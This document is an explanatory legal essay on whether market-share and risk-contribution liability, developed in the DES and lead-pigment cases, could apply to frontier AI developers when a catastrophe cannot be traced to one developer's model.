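# Market-share and risk-contribution liability for frontier AI developers

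## When several firms could have caused the same catastrophe

Market-share liability is a rule in American injury law for cases in which several firms made the same harmful product and nobody can show which firm's product injured the victim. Each firm pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market. The rule goes back to *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California Supreme Court case about the anti-miscarriage drug DES. Some 200 companies had made DES, which caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. Wisconsin has a variant, risk-contribution liability, under which a defendant pays according to how much it added to the risk, and sales are only one of several factors.

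A few legal scholars now want to extend the idea to frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It is unclear whether courts or legislatures could apply such a rule to AI, or whether it would make developers more careful while they race one another.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk". According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the definition begins with a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. That threshold is low for this literature, which is usually concerned with thousands of deaths or more.

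Suppose a small group with some training in biology wants to start an epidemic. It downloads an AI model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers anyone needs to run the model on their own machines. The model helps the group complete laboratory steps it could not have managed alone, and the virus kills 20,000 people. The police find the laboratory and notes showing that an AI model supplied the missing steps. But the group has wiped its computers, and four developers had by then published models good enough for the job. The widow of one victim goes to a lawyer without knowing which developer's model the group used.

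### What she would have to prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person (the plaintiff) can claim money from whoever committed it (the defendant). The standard claim is negligence. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, lists its elements as duty, breach, causation and damages, and notes that they differ little from state to state.

Duty is usually easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A developer breaches the duty by failing to take that care. A court would consider whether the developer had violated a safety statute or skipped precautions that the rest of the industry takes. Damages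 are the plaintiff's losses, measured in money.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. One version covers defective products, where courts examine the product itself rather than the maker's conduct, as the Supreme Court of California explains in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Another version covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and judges are slow to add activities to that category. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Strict liability would be of limited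 help to the widow, because she would still have to prove causation.

Causation has a factual part and an evaluative part. For the factual part, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). The evaluative part, called proximate cause, is mostly about whether harm of this general type was foreseeable. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks courts should interpret foreseeability broadly for AI, since developers know that their models can fail in dangerous ways even when they cannot predict the particular failure.

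In a negligence case, the widow must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, was a but-for cause of her husband's death. If she complains that the developer skipped a round of safety testing, she must show that the testing would have led the developer, for example, to hold the model back or add a safeguard that stopped the group. Some scholars think the opacity of AI models will defeat many claims at this step. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the proof of causation when strict proof would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In one well-known federal decision, the court allowed a jury to infer causation where an act was wrongful because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened.

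That reply helps link a known defendant's carelessness to the harm, but it doesn't help identify which of the four developers supplied the model. The ordinary standard of proof is "more likely than not", and if the group was equally likely to have used any of the four models, the chance for each is 25 percent. The widow can therefore be certain that one of the four developers supplied the model and still lose to all of them. All but two of the DES suits that courts had decided before *Sindell* ended this way.

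### Who pays when several defendants are liable

If a plaintiff wins against more than one developer, the court must still decide how much she can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole judgment from any one of them, and that defendant may then seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share.

Several liability and joint and several liability give different results when some makers are bankrupt or out of the court's reach. Suppose a plaintiff wins a $1 million judgment, and the makers who can still pay hold 80 percent of the market. Under several liability she collects $800,000. Under joint and several liability she collects the full $1 million, and she may collect it all from a maker with 5 percent of the market, which then has to recover the other makers' shares from them. The Supreme Court of California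 said in *Brown* that the choice decides whether plaintiffs or defendants bear the loss from absent or insolvent makers. In a catastrophe, that 20 percent shortfall could be billions of dollars.

### How liability is supposed to deter

Liability is meant to compensate victims and prevent harm. For catastrophic harm, prevention matters more, because no payment can undo an epidemic. Liability encourages prevention because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money on avoiding it.

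In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident. More safety work would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $50 million. A developer that will have to pay for the accident in full should do the work if it costs less than $50 million, which is also when the work is worthwhile for everyone else. A developer that will never pay lacks this incentive, though it may still care about its reputation or its conscience.

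Weil argues that liability matters most for people who aren't the company's customers. A user harmed by a chatbot can switch to a competitor, which gives the company a small incentive to prevent such harm. Most people who die in an epidemic were never customers, so without liability or regulation their losses cost the company nothing.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which liability rule deters best. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, so the rule gives it a reason to meet the legal standard of care but not to exceed it. Weil expects judges to consider only whether the developer used established safety techniques, not whether anyone should have built such a model, and therefore favors strict liability. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would apply the standard so narrowly, noting that drug companies can breach their duty simply by selling a drug that is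 too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases, because developers would pay for all the harm while capturing only part of the benefit.

Both sides need the developer to face a real threat of having to pay. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the safety work in the example would be worth $5 million to the developer instead of $50 million.

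### Three ways the claim can fail

The widow's claim can fail at three different points, which are easy to confuse because in each case a developer does not pay.

One is the identification problem, as in the case described so far. The group used a particular developer's model, but nobody can tell whose because the evidence is gone. How often this happens depends partly on the developers. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can log who used it and for what, whereas a published model runs on the attacker's machine and leaves the developer with no record. Ramakrishnan concludes that the causation requirement gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release, because publishing the weights makes misuse more likely but also makes it harder for victims to prove causation.

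In a variant of this case, the police recover a hard disk that shows which model the group used. The developer argues that three rivals had published equally good models, so if its own model had not existed or had come with better safeguards, the group would have used one of the others and the same 20,000 people would have died. This is the substitution problem. Read literally, the but-for test clears the developer on this argument, and it would have cleared each of the three rivals in the same way. None of them would then count as a cause, even though the deaths could not have happened if none of the four models had existed. Who did what is known, and the dispute is over whether the group would have switched and whether the rival model would have served as well. The answer has to come from the older rules courts have for harms with more than one sufficient cause.

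Developers can reason the same way long before anyone sues. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, on why he stopped delaying work on AI and humanoid robots: "it's happening whether I do it or not." If every developer believes that about its own contribution, none sees much point in holding back alone.

Even if the widow and the other families identify the model and answer the substitution argument, the company may be unable to pay the damages. For scale, Friedman cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay judgment-proof, and its insolvency weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If the developer in the earlier example has assets of $2 billion, it stands to lose $2 billion in the accident, not $10 billion,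 so the safety work is worth only $10 million to it.

Judges created market-share liability to address the identification problem. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California wrote of interchangeable goods that harm consumers and "cannot be traced to any specific producer". The plaintiff must still know which product harmed her. Judith Sindell knew that the drug was DES and lacked only the maker's name. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login a criminal has stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Market shares can't help that plaintiff. The widow can get as far as she does only because the police found the notes.

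The rule does not answer the substitution argument, because it fills gaps in the evidence and no evidence is missing here. It may ease the insolvency problem a little, since four companies can pay a shared loss more easily than one can pay all of it. But this is a side effect, and even four companies together could not pay for a pandemic.

Friedman's proposal shows why insolvency should be treated separately from the problem of identifying which firm caused the harm. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the excess, each in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue. This resembles market-share liability, since several firms pay fixed proportions for a harm that at most one of them caused. But the scheme applies only after a court has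 held a particular developer liable, so a victim who cannot prove which developer caused the harm would get nothing from it. Friedman concedes that it would have much less effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

### What the case for AI rests on so far

The argument for extending market-share liability to AI is mainly by analogy. Lior argues that a few very large companies dominate the industry, that they sell similar models, and that harms may surface only years later, as the DES cancers did. Lior also predicts that the rule would encourage companies to document and track what they release, but describes the doctrine as "rejected or simply underexplored" for AI and acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything except DES. Friedman instead draws on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails and on federal deposit insurance. Nobody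 has yet observed AI developers under either kind of rule, so claims about how they would respond come from economic theory or from other industries.

No known ruling applies market-share liability to an AI model as of December 2026, though an unpublicized trial-court order may exist. Current suits give judges little occasion to apply it because the developer is known. Ramakrishnan lists about a dozen early tort complaints over chatbots and similar systems, against OpenAI, xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, and the plaintiff names the developer in each. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.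 According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The dispute is therefore about foreseeability and duty, not about which company made the model.

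## What the DES cases decided

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic drug that acts like the hormone estrogen. British researchers invented it in 1937 and never patented it, so any drug company could make it. In 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving it for preventing miscarriages. In 1952 the agency stopped treating DES as a new drug, so companies could begin selling it without filing an application. The Supreme Court of California cited estimates in *Sindell* that between 1.5 and 3 million women took it during pregnancy. The drug may never have worked, and by 1953 medical researchers were questioning whether it prevented miscarriages.

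DES harmed the daughters these women were carrying. By the same estimates, 30 to 90 percent of them had adenosis, a precancerous growth. Hundreds and perhaps thousands had a fast-spreading cancer of the vagina or cervix, which appears at least 10 or 12 years after exposure and requires radical surgery. In 1971 the physician Arthur Herbst and several colleagues published a study linking the cancer to DES, and later that year the FDA ended the drug's use in pregnancy.

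A daughter who fell ill usually had no way to find out which company had made the pills her mother took. The New York Court of Appeals listed the reasons in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). All DES had the same chemical composition, and pharmacists filled prescriptions from whatever they had in stock. About 300 companies made the drug, entering and leaving the market over 24 years. By the time anyone had a reason to ask, records had disappeared and witnesses had died. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984), the plaintiff's mother could recall only a little white pill, smaller than an aspirin, and she wasn't certain of that. At least 120 companies had been selling tablets of the strength she took.

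### Why existing doctrines failed in Sindell

Judith Sindell sued eleven drug companies on behalf of herself and other women in her position. The trial court dismissed her case because she could not name the maker of the drug. Five of the companies remained in the case when it reached the Supreme Court of California. Her lawyers relied on three existing doctrines that sometimes let a plaintiff win without identifying who injured her, but the court found that none of them applied.

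Alternative liability comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), an earlier decision of the same court. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and one shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose it was. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, so each had to show that his own shot had missed. Neither could, and the court held them jointly and severally liable. It reasoned that both had been negligent and that the victim would otherwise recover nothing.

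The drug companies objected that this rule applies only when the defendants know more than the plaintiff about what happened. The court disagreed, since neither hunter had been in a better position than the victim to know whose shot had hit. But it still rejected Sindell's argument because there were so many companies. In *Summers* both possible culprits were in court, so the judges knew that one of the two men had done it. Some 200 companies had made DES, so it was quite possible that none of the five defendants had made the pills in question.

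The widow in the epidemic case is closer to the wounded hunter than Sindell was, because only four developers could have supplied the model. If she can sue all four and prove that each acted wrongfully, she may not need market shares at all. Michigan's highest court let DES daughters proceed on alternative liability after they alleged that they had sued every known maker from the relevant period, as the Washington Supreme Court recounts in *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984). But proving that all four were at fault could be difficult. In an earlier California case, a man injured by a defective saber sued the only two companies that could have made it and lost to both, because he claimed only that one of them had made a defective weapon. Market-share liability also requires proof that each defendant did something wrong, even though it replaces proof of who made the product.

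Sindell's lawyers also argued concerted action, the doctrine that makes every driver in an illegal street race liable when one of them hits somebody. It requires at least a tacit agreement to do the wrongful act. The DES makers had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but the court saw this as ordinary business imitation. Treating it as an agreement would have made almost any manufacturer liable for the defective products of its whole industry, even when it could prove that another company made the item that caused the injury. Using the same formula did not amount to an agreement either, because federal law required every DES maker to follow it.

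Enterprise liability, the remaining doctrine, rested on a single federal decision, *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972). Thirteen children hurt by blasting caps in twelve separate accidents sued six companies that made up virtually the whole American industry, along with its trade association. The companies had all left warnings off the individual caps and had in effect handed some of their safety work to the association. The judge thought this could amount to joint control of the risk. On that theory, the inadequate industry standard causes the injury, and everyone who follows it shares responsibility.

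The Supreme Court of California gave three reasons for not extending *Hall* to DES. First, the judge in *Hall* had warned that a rule suitable for five or ten producers might be unreasonable for a large number of small ones. Second, the DES makers had not delegated safety to a trade association. Third, the FDA controlled much of how companies tested and labeled drugs, so the court thought it unfair to make a company pay for another's product merely because it had followed standards largely set by the government. *Hall* was also weak authority, since the children's cases with known outcomes ended in judgments for the defendants on other grounds.

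### What the court put in their place

The court returned to the hunters' case but calculated the odds differently. It considered the companies' shares of the market, since five companies out of 200 would be unlikely to include the right maker if all had sold equal amounts. Sindell's lawyers asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six others had produced 90 percent of the DES on the market. If so, there was a 90 percent chance that one of them had made the pills Sindell's mother took, and only a 10 percent chance that the real maker would escape liability.

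Under the new rule, the plaintiff must sue enough companies to account for a "substantial share" of the pills her mother could have been given. Each company must then pay according to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the suit by proving that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. Defendants may bring in makers that the plaintiff did not sue.

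The court did not say how large a substantial share has to be. It declined to adopt the threshold of 75 to 80 percent that Naomi Sheiner suggested in a *Fordham Law Review* article proposing a similar rule.

Sheiner's article also supplied the main defense of the rule's fairness. Suppose 1,000 daughters suffer equal injuries, and one company sold a fifth of the pills. If every daughter could identify who made her mother's pills, the company with a fifth of sales would pay about 200 of them in full. If none can, it pays a fifth of each daughter's damages, which comes to about the same total. The court accepted that real market shares would be less exact, and compared estimating them to the way juries already assign rough percentages of fault in accident cases.

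The argument that payments even out across cases works only when there are many injuries. If an epidemic started with one AI model and four developers each paid a quarter of the damages, three of them would have paid for a disaster that a competitor's model made possible, and no later cases would correct the error.

*Sindell* was a four-to-three decision that only allowed the lawsuit to go to trial. The court called the difficulties of defining a market and measuring shares "matters of proof" and left them for later.

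### Four versions of the rule

Those difficulties led the Wisconsin Supreme Court to adopt a different rule in *Collins*. The court thought that defining the DES market and dividing it accurately was nearly impossible, because many companies had lost their records or no longer existed. It also didn't want every case to include a second, smaller trial about market shares. But it was unwilling to leave Therese Collins with nothing, partly because Wisconsin's constitution entitles people to a remedy for their injuries.

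It therefore asked how much each company had contributed to the risk. A plaintiff in Wisconsin can sue a single company that sold the type of DES her mother took, and can recover all her damages from it. The company may bring others into the case, and the jury then divides the liability among them. The court listed factors that a jury may consider:

- whether the company tested DES for safety and effectiveness in pregnancy
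- how large a role it played in getting FDA approval
- its market share in the relevant area
- whether it led or followed other companies in making or selling the drug
- whether it warned of the dangers
- whether it kept selling after it knew or should have known of them
- whether it took steps to reduce the risk

In California, two companies with equal sales owe equal amounts once a court has held both liable, even if one was far more careless. In Wisconsin, the less careless company can argue for a smaller share. Shares are harder to predict there, because the court gave no weights to the factors that determine them and let trial judges add others. Creating a risk was not enough by itself to make a company liable, and a company could avoid liability by proving that its DES could not have reached the plaintiff's mother. Wisconsin courts later applied the rule to lead paint, whose makers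 did not all sell the same product.

Later that year the Washington Supreme Court adopted a rule closer to California's but with a different starting point. Companies that cannot clear themselves begin with equal shares totaling 100 percent. A company that proves its actual share pays only that share, and the companies that cannot prove theirs divide what is left. Companies may clear themselves with quite indirect evidence. Squibb left the Martin family's case partly because the mother had paid $2.25 for twenty tablets, while pharmacies paid Squibb $3.20 for the same quantity.

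In *George v. Parke-Davis* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court clarified its 1984 ruling at a federal court's request. It said the market should be as narrow as the evidence allows, down to the one pharmacy where the mother bought her pills. County, state or national figures can be used when local ones are missing. The best measure of market share is the number of pills sold of the right type and strength, not revenue. Because shares start out equal, a solvent company could have reduced its own by adding bankrupt companies to the case. The court allowed this only if the solvent company can prove what the bankrupt company actually sold.

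Wisconsin and Washington had both rejected *Sindell* partly because they suspected that it made the companies in court cover the shares of absent companies. In the Washington Supreme Court's example, a plaintiff with $100,000 in damages sues companies that together hold 60 percent of the market, one of which has 20 percent. If that company owes only its own share, it pays $20,000. If the companies in court must cover the whole judgment, it pays a third, or $33,333.

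In *Brown* (1988), the Supreme Court of California limited each defendant's liability to its market share of the damages. The court reasoned that joint and several liability would make what a company owed depend on its ability to pay rather than on the chance that it had caused the injury. It also rejected a compromise that would have increased every defendant's share proportionally until the plaintiff recovered her full damages. The court barred plaintiffs who rely on market shares from suing for fraud or breach of warranty. To prove fraud, a plaintiff must show what a particular company knew when it made a false statement, and the court saw no way to prove this without identifying the company.

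When *Hymowitz* reached New York's highest court, nearly 500 similar suits were pending in the state. The legislature had just given women one year to bring DES claims that had expired before they could have known they were ill. The judges wanted a rule they could apply to all these cases. They chose a national market because trying smaller areas in California had led to years of litigation before the parties there compiled national figures. Like California, they made liability several only, so each manufacturer owed no more than its own share of the damages.

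New York's main departure was to make a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy pay in proportion to its share of the national market, even if it could prove that it did not make the pills the plaintiff's mother took. The court reasoned that a company that had sold a pill with a recognizable shape, or only to certain pharmacies, was no less to blame than the others, and that letting it off would be a windfall. Only companies that had never sold DES for pregnancy could avoid liability. The court acknowledged that a company's payments might not match the harm it had caused in New York, because it based liability on the danger each company had created for the public at large.

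One judge, Milton Mollen, objected that no other state with a rule of this kind had refused to let companies clear themselves. He would have let them do so and made the remaining companies jointly and severally liable, so that plaintiffs recovered in full. The majority replied that a small company could then owe the full amount of every judgment merely because its pills looked ordinary.

### One claim under all four rules

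Suppose four companies sold DES for use in pregnancy. Maple had 50 percent of national sales, Oak 20 percent, and Pine and Rowan 15 percent each. Rowan went bankrupt long ago, so a daughter whose mother took DES sues the other three. Her mother remembers white tablets, and Oak can prove that it sold only red capsules. A jury finds all three defendants negligent, and the court sets the daughter's damages at $1 million.

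In New York, Oak's proof doesn't help it. Maple pays $500,000, Oak $200,000 and Pine $150,000, so the daughter collects $850,000 and loses only Rowan's share.

In California, Oak pays nothing because it cleared itself. If the others' shares stay as they were, Maple pays $500,000 and Pine pays $150,000, so the daughter collects $650,000. *Sindell* did not settle whether a court should recalculate the shares after a company clears itself. If the court recalculated them without Oak's sales, the daughter would collect $812,500. The court in *Brown* refused to expand shares, which points toward the lower figure.

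In Washington, the relevant market is the white tablets sold at the mother's pharmacy. If Maple finds old invoices proving it supplied 40 percent of them, Pine has lost its records, and nobody can establish what Rowan sold there, then Maple pays $400,000, Pine pays the remaining $600,000, and the daughter recovers her full $1 million. If Pine then found records showing a 35 percent share, it would pay $350,000, and the daughter's total would fall to $750,000.

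In Wisconsin, Oak again drops out, and the jury weighs the conduct of the other two. It might assign 70 percent to Maple, which led the effort to get FDA approval, and 30 percent to Pine, which followed. The daughter collects the full $1 million. If she had sued only Pine, and Pine had not brought Maple into the case, Pine would have owed all of it.

| State | Market used | Can a company clear itself? | Missing shares | Daughter collects |
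|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | National, after attempts at smaller areas | Yes | The plaintiff bears them | $650,000 |
| Wisconsin | None required; sales are one factor among several | Yes | The jury divides 100 percent among the companies in court | $1,000,000 |
| Washington | As local as the evidence allows | Yes | Companies that cannot prove their own share absorb them; if all can, or if a bankrupt company's share is known, the plaintiff bears the loss | $1,000,000 |
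| New York | National | Only if it never sold DES for pregnancy | The plaintiff bears them | $850,000 |

The amount Pine owes varies more across the four states than the amount the daughter recovers. Pine owes $150,000 in California and New York, $300,000 in Wisconsin and $600,000 in Washington, where losing its records adds $250,000. Washington's version is the only one of the four that directly increases what a company owes for losing its sales records, which gives companies a reason to keep them.

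### The courts that refused

Most courts that heard DES cases did not adopt any of these rules. According to the law review comment *Into the Quagmire*, the majority dismissed the suit when the plaintiff could not identify the brand. The judges in *Martin* counted South Dakota among the states in favor, but only a federal trial court there had accepted the theory, not the state's supreme court. Missouri's highest court offered no remedy, and Iowa's thought that any change should come from the legislature.

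The Illinois Supreme Court rejected market-share liability after the state's lower courts had accepted versions of it. Sandra Smith's mother got her tablets from a Chicago clinic that dispensed drugs by number, and her prescription was for "Tab 98". The clinic's surviving papers listed several DES suppliers but didn't connect any of them to the mother's tablets. Smith sued 138 companies. An Eli Lilly employee counted 81 companies that had sold tablets of that strength at the time, 63 of which Smith had not sued. Eight defendants remained after early motions and exculpation. The trial judge adopted California's rule, and the appeals court replaced it with Washington's.

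In *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected both market-share and risk-contribution liability. It reasoned that requiring a plaintiff to identify the defendant both assigns blame and limits a business's liability, and that without such a limit people might give up useful activities. The court also noted that four states had accepted some form of market-share liability, but no two agreed on the remedy. *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability* (Zitzer and Ginsberg, 1991) identifies the court's unwillingness to abandon a traditional principle as the hallmark of the opinion.

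The Illinois Appellate Court noted in *Wysocki v. Reed* (1991) that *Smith* neither accepted nor rejected alternative liability. So a plaintiff with two or three possible defendants, all of them in court, could still argue from the hunters' case.

California's experience partly answers Wisconsin's objection about missing records. When *Brown* reached the state's highest court, the San Francisco court was handling at least 69 DES suits together, and a typical complaint named 170 or more companies. The parties eventually produced national market figures, though it took years. Because every 25-milligram tablet was equally dangerous, a company's share of the tablets was also its share of the danger. Courts can make the rule work where companies sell identical products and enough sales data survive.

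The cases are much weaker evidence about deterrence. The Supreme Court of California expected liability to encourage safer products, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court expected it to make companies test their drugs properly. The companies in *Collins* predicted that it would drive them out of generic drugs, where buyers cannot tell one maker's pills from another's. The court replied that companies which tested their products would have little to fear. Neither side offered data on how drug companies had responded to liability. In *Brown*, however, the Supreme Court of California refused to hold drug companies strictly liable for the design of prescription drugs because that might discourage them from developing new ones.

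The timing of the cases also prevents a simple before-and-after comparison. Companies had stopped selling DES for use in pregnancy nine years before *Sindell*, so the ruling could not change how they tested or sold it for that purpose. Any effect on safety would have to appear in later products, where FDA requirements and ordinary lawsuits also influenced companies. In Wisconsin the rule even removed one deterrent, because a plaintiff who cannot identify the company that injured her cannot collect punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter reckless conduct.

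## Court cases on products that differ in danger

Courts could divide DES liability by sales because the drug was equally dangerous whoever made it. If one company's tablets had been twice as dangerous as the others, its market share would have understated the harm it probably caused. Few products are as uniform as DES, and courts usually refuse to divide liability by market share unless the product is "fungible".

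In *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), the law professor Rostron complains that courts use "fungible" in three senses without separating them. They may mean that buyers can use one maker's product in place of another's, that nobody can tell the products apart, or that the products are equally dangerous. Rostron argues that equal danger makes sales a fair way to divide the damages, while the other two senses only help explain why a plaintiff can't identify the maker.

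By Rostron's count, courts in reported decisions had applied market-share liability to only five products besides DES: mineral spirits, the gasoline additive MTBE, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, blood-clotting proteins, and asbestos brake pads. A year after that count, Wisconsin applied its own variant to lead pigment.

### Lead pigment in Wisconsin

Steven Thomas was born in 1990 and spent his early childhood in rented houses in Milwaukee. He swallowed paint chips and dust in two of them, built in 1900 and 1905. His medical expert said the lead had permanently damaged his cognitive abilities. He settled with the insurers of two landlords for about $324,000. He also sued seven companies that had made white lead carbonate, the main pigment in lead paint, or had taken over firms that made it. Chemical tests had ruled out the other lead pigments, but he could not tell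 which company's white lead was on the walls. One house had 18 layers of paint, 16 of them containing lead.

In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), a majority of the Wisconsin Supreme Court extended risk-contribution liability from DES to white lead. The companies objected that white lead came in three chemical compounds, which also differed in particle size and in how well they covered a surface. The majority replied that fungible products do not have to be chemically identical, and found white lead fungible in all three of Rostron's senses. Every form did the same job in paint, and the physical differences were visible only under a microscope. On danger, the majority relied on Thomas's toxicologist, who said that the body absorbs lead from all three compounds in much the same way. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the court had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Thomas.

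Justice Wilcox, dissenting, pointed out that the lead content of even pigment made to one formula could vary by up to 10 percent, and that painters and paint companies mixed in as much pigment as they liked. Two batches of paint that covered a wall equally well might contain very different amounts of lead. Wilcox and the toxicologist could both be right, because an ounce of lead may be equally poisonous whoever made the pigment, even if cans of paint differ in danger. Rostron notes the same ambiguity in DES, whose pills came in different doses and so were equally dangerous only by the milligram. Whether products are equally dangerous can depend on the unit a court chooses.

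The companies' other main objection concerned the length of the period in question. A woman took DES within a nine-month pregnancy, so a company could clear itself by proving that it wasn't selling the drug then, but someone could have painted Thomas's walls with lead at any point over more than 70 years. A company therefore had to prove that it had not made or marketed white lead at any time since the houses were built, or had not sold it in the area. DuPont made the pigment only from 1917 to 1924, but it could not use those dates to clear itself because they fell within the period.

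The majority said the companies were in effect asking to be excused because "they got away with it for too long". That is a fair reply about blame, but the objection was also about proof, because a longer period makes it more likely that any given defendant had nothing to do with a particular house. The majority conceded that its procedure might hold some innocent companies liable, and accepted this, as it had in the DES case, in order to give plaintiffs a remedy.

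Thomas still had to prove the rest of his case, including that white lead had caused his injuries. This was difficult because lead also reaches children through water, food and soil, and many other things can impair a child's thinking. DES daughters could prove this step more easily because their cancer was so rare.

Pennsylvania's highest court had reached the opposite result in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997). The paint in that case could have gone onto the walls at any time over more than a century, so no set of market shares would have matched each company's chance of having supplied it. The court also found that lead paints differed in how much lead they contained and in how readily the body absorbed it. Thomas's toxicologist later gave the opposite view on absorption in Wisconsin.

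More precise dating of the paint might not have saved the Pennsylvania claim. In a 1993 lead-paint case from Massachusetts, the plaintiff's expert dated one layer to 1933–1939 and another to 1955–1969. A federal appeals court still thought these periods were too long for average market shares to show who had probably supplied the paint. According to Wilcox, *Thomas* made Wisconsin the only state to apply any form of collective liability in lead-paint cases with facts like these.

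### The legislature responds

In 2011, the Wisconsin legislature restored the ordinary rules of causation for product cases, with an exception that covers DES and little else. The exception applies only if the plaintiff has no other remedy and the makers sold a chemically and physically identical product in generic packaging. Legislators used the 2013 budget bill to extend the new law to suits already filed, according to the Wisconsin Civil Justice Council, an advocacy group.

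Ernest Gibson, whose family had moved into a Milwaukee house with lead paint in 1997, brought one of those suits. A federal trial judge in the Eastern District of Wisconsin had thrown out his claim against one company in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co et al*. The judge ruled that holding the company liable under *Thomas* would violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which limits how arbitrarily a state may take someone's property.

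The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, reversed that ruling in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co.*, in an opinion by Judge Chang (2014). The court reasoned that the Constitution gives states broad freedom to develop their own common law (Justia's summary, *Gibson v. Am. Cyanamid Co*, 2014). It also held that the 2013 law could not end Gibson's suit, because he already had a right to his claim when the legislature acted and Wisconsin's constitution protected that right. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court split three to three on this second question, so the Seventh Circuit's answer still governed the federal cases.

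Companies could raise the same federal objection to any rule that makes them pay without proof that their product caused the harm. A federal appeals court answered this objection in *Gibson*, but only courts within the Seventh Circuit have to follow that decision.

### The verdicts in Burton

*Gibson* preserved the suits filed between the 2005 decision and the 2011 law. Judge St. Eve (2021) put their number at about 170 in *Burton v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company*. The first three plaintiffs to reach trial were Glenn Burton, Ravon Owens and Cesar Sifuentes, who all had lead poisoning as young children in Milwaukee. A jury found DuPont, Sherwin-Williams and Armstrong Containers liable and awarded each man $2 million, though the trial judge later cut Burton's award to $800,000.

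The judge had planned a second phase, in which the jury would divide the damages using market share and the other factors from the DES case. The three companies agreed on a division instead. They assigned 12.5 percent to National Lead, a leading pigment maker that had settled before trial, and split the rest. So the jury never weighed a company's sales against its conduct, which is the hardest part of Wisconsin's rule to predict.

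The Seventh Circuit overturned the verdicts in 2021. Judge St. Eve identified three legal errors about the scope of liability, only one of which concerned risk contribution. The trial judge had let the jury hold companies liable for selling paint made with other companies' pigment. St. Eve held that Wisconsin's rule covers only the makers of the pigment, because the pigment was fungible and the paint was not. For DuPont, the error had extended the period of possible liability from seven years to nearly fifty.

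The other two errors concerned what counts as wrongdoing. The trial judge had let the jury find negligence if ending sales of white lead for homes would have cost less than the harm to children multiplied by its probability. St. Eve held that in Wisconsin a company is not negligent merely for selling a dangerous product. The plaintiff must prove a defect in how the company made the product, designed it or warned about it. The plaintiffs could not claim a design defect, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court had ruled in 2009 that lead cannot be a design defect in lead pigment, which would not exist without it. The judge had also let the jury hold Sherwin-Williams and Armstrong strictly liable for failing to warn, although they had no duty to warn and nobody had proved that a warning would have prevented the injuries.

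Sherwin-Williams won outright, DuPont got a new trial, and Armstrong won on one claim and got a new trial on the other (Mealey's, 2021). The law blog Product Law Perspective reported that the trial judge ruled for all three companies in March 2022 without a second trial, after fifteen years of litigation.

The appeals court left the risk-contribution rule in place and refused to reconsider *Gibson*. The three men lost in 2021 largely because they could not show that the companies had done anything wrongful under Wisconsin law. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a drug company that is negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. In Wisconsin, that danger would presumably have to count as a design defect.

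### Gasoline, brake pads and blood products

Courts have also had to decide how much variation they can ignore. Oil companies added MTBE to gasoline, and it got into groundwater when gasoline leaked. MTBE made up as little as 2 percent of some companies' gasoline and as much as 15 percent of others', so a gallon from one company could do several times as much damage as a gallon from another. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2001 that market-share liability could still apply. Rostron's explanation is that a gallon of MTBE is equally harmful whoever added it, so a court can base market shares on the additive instead of the gasoline.

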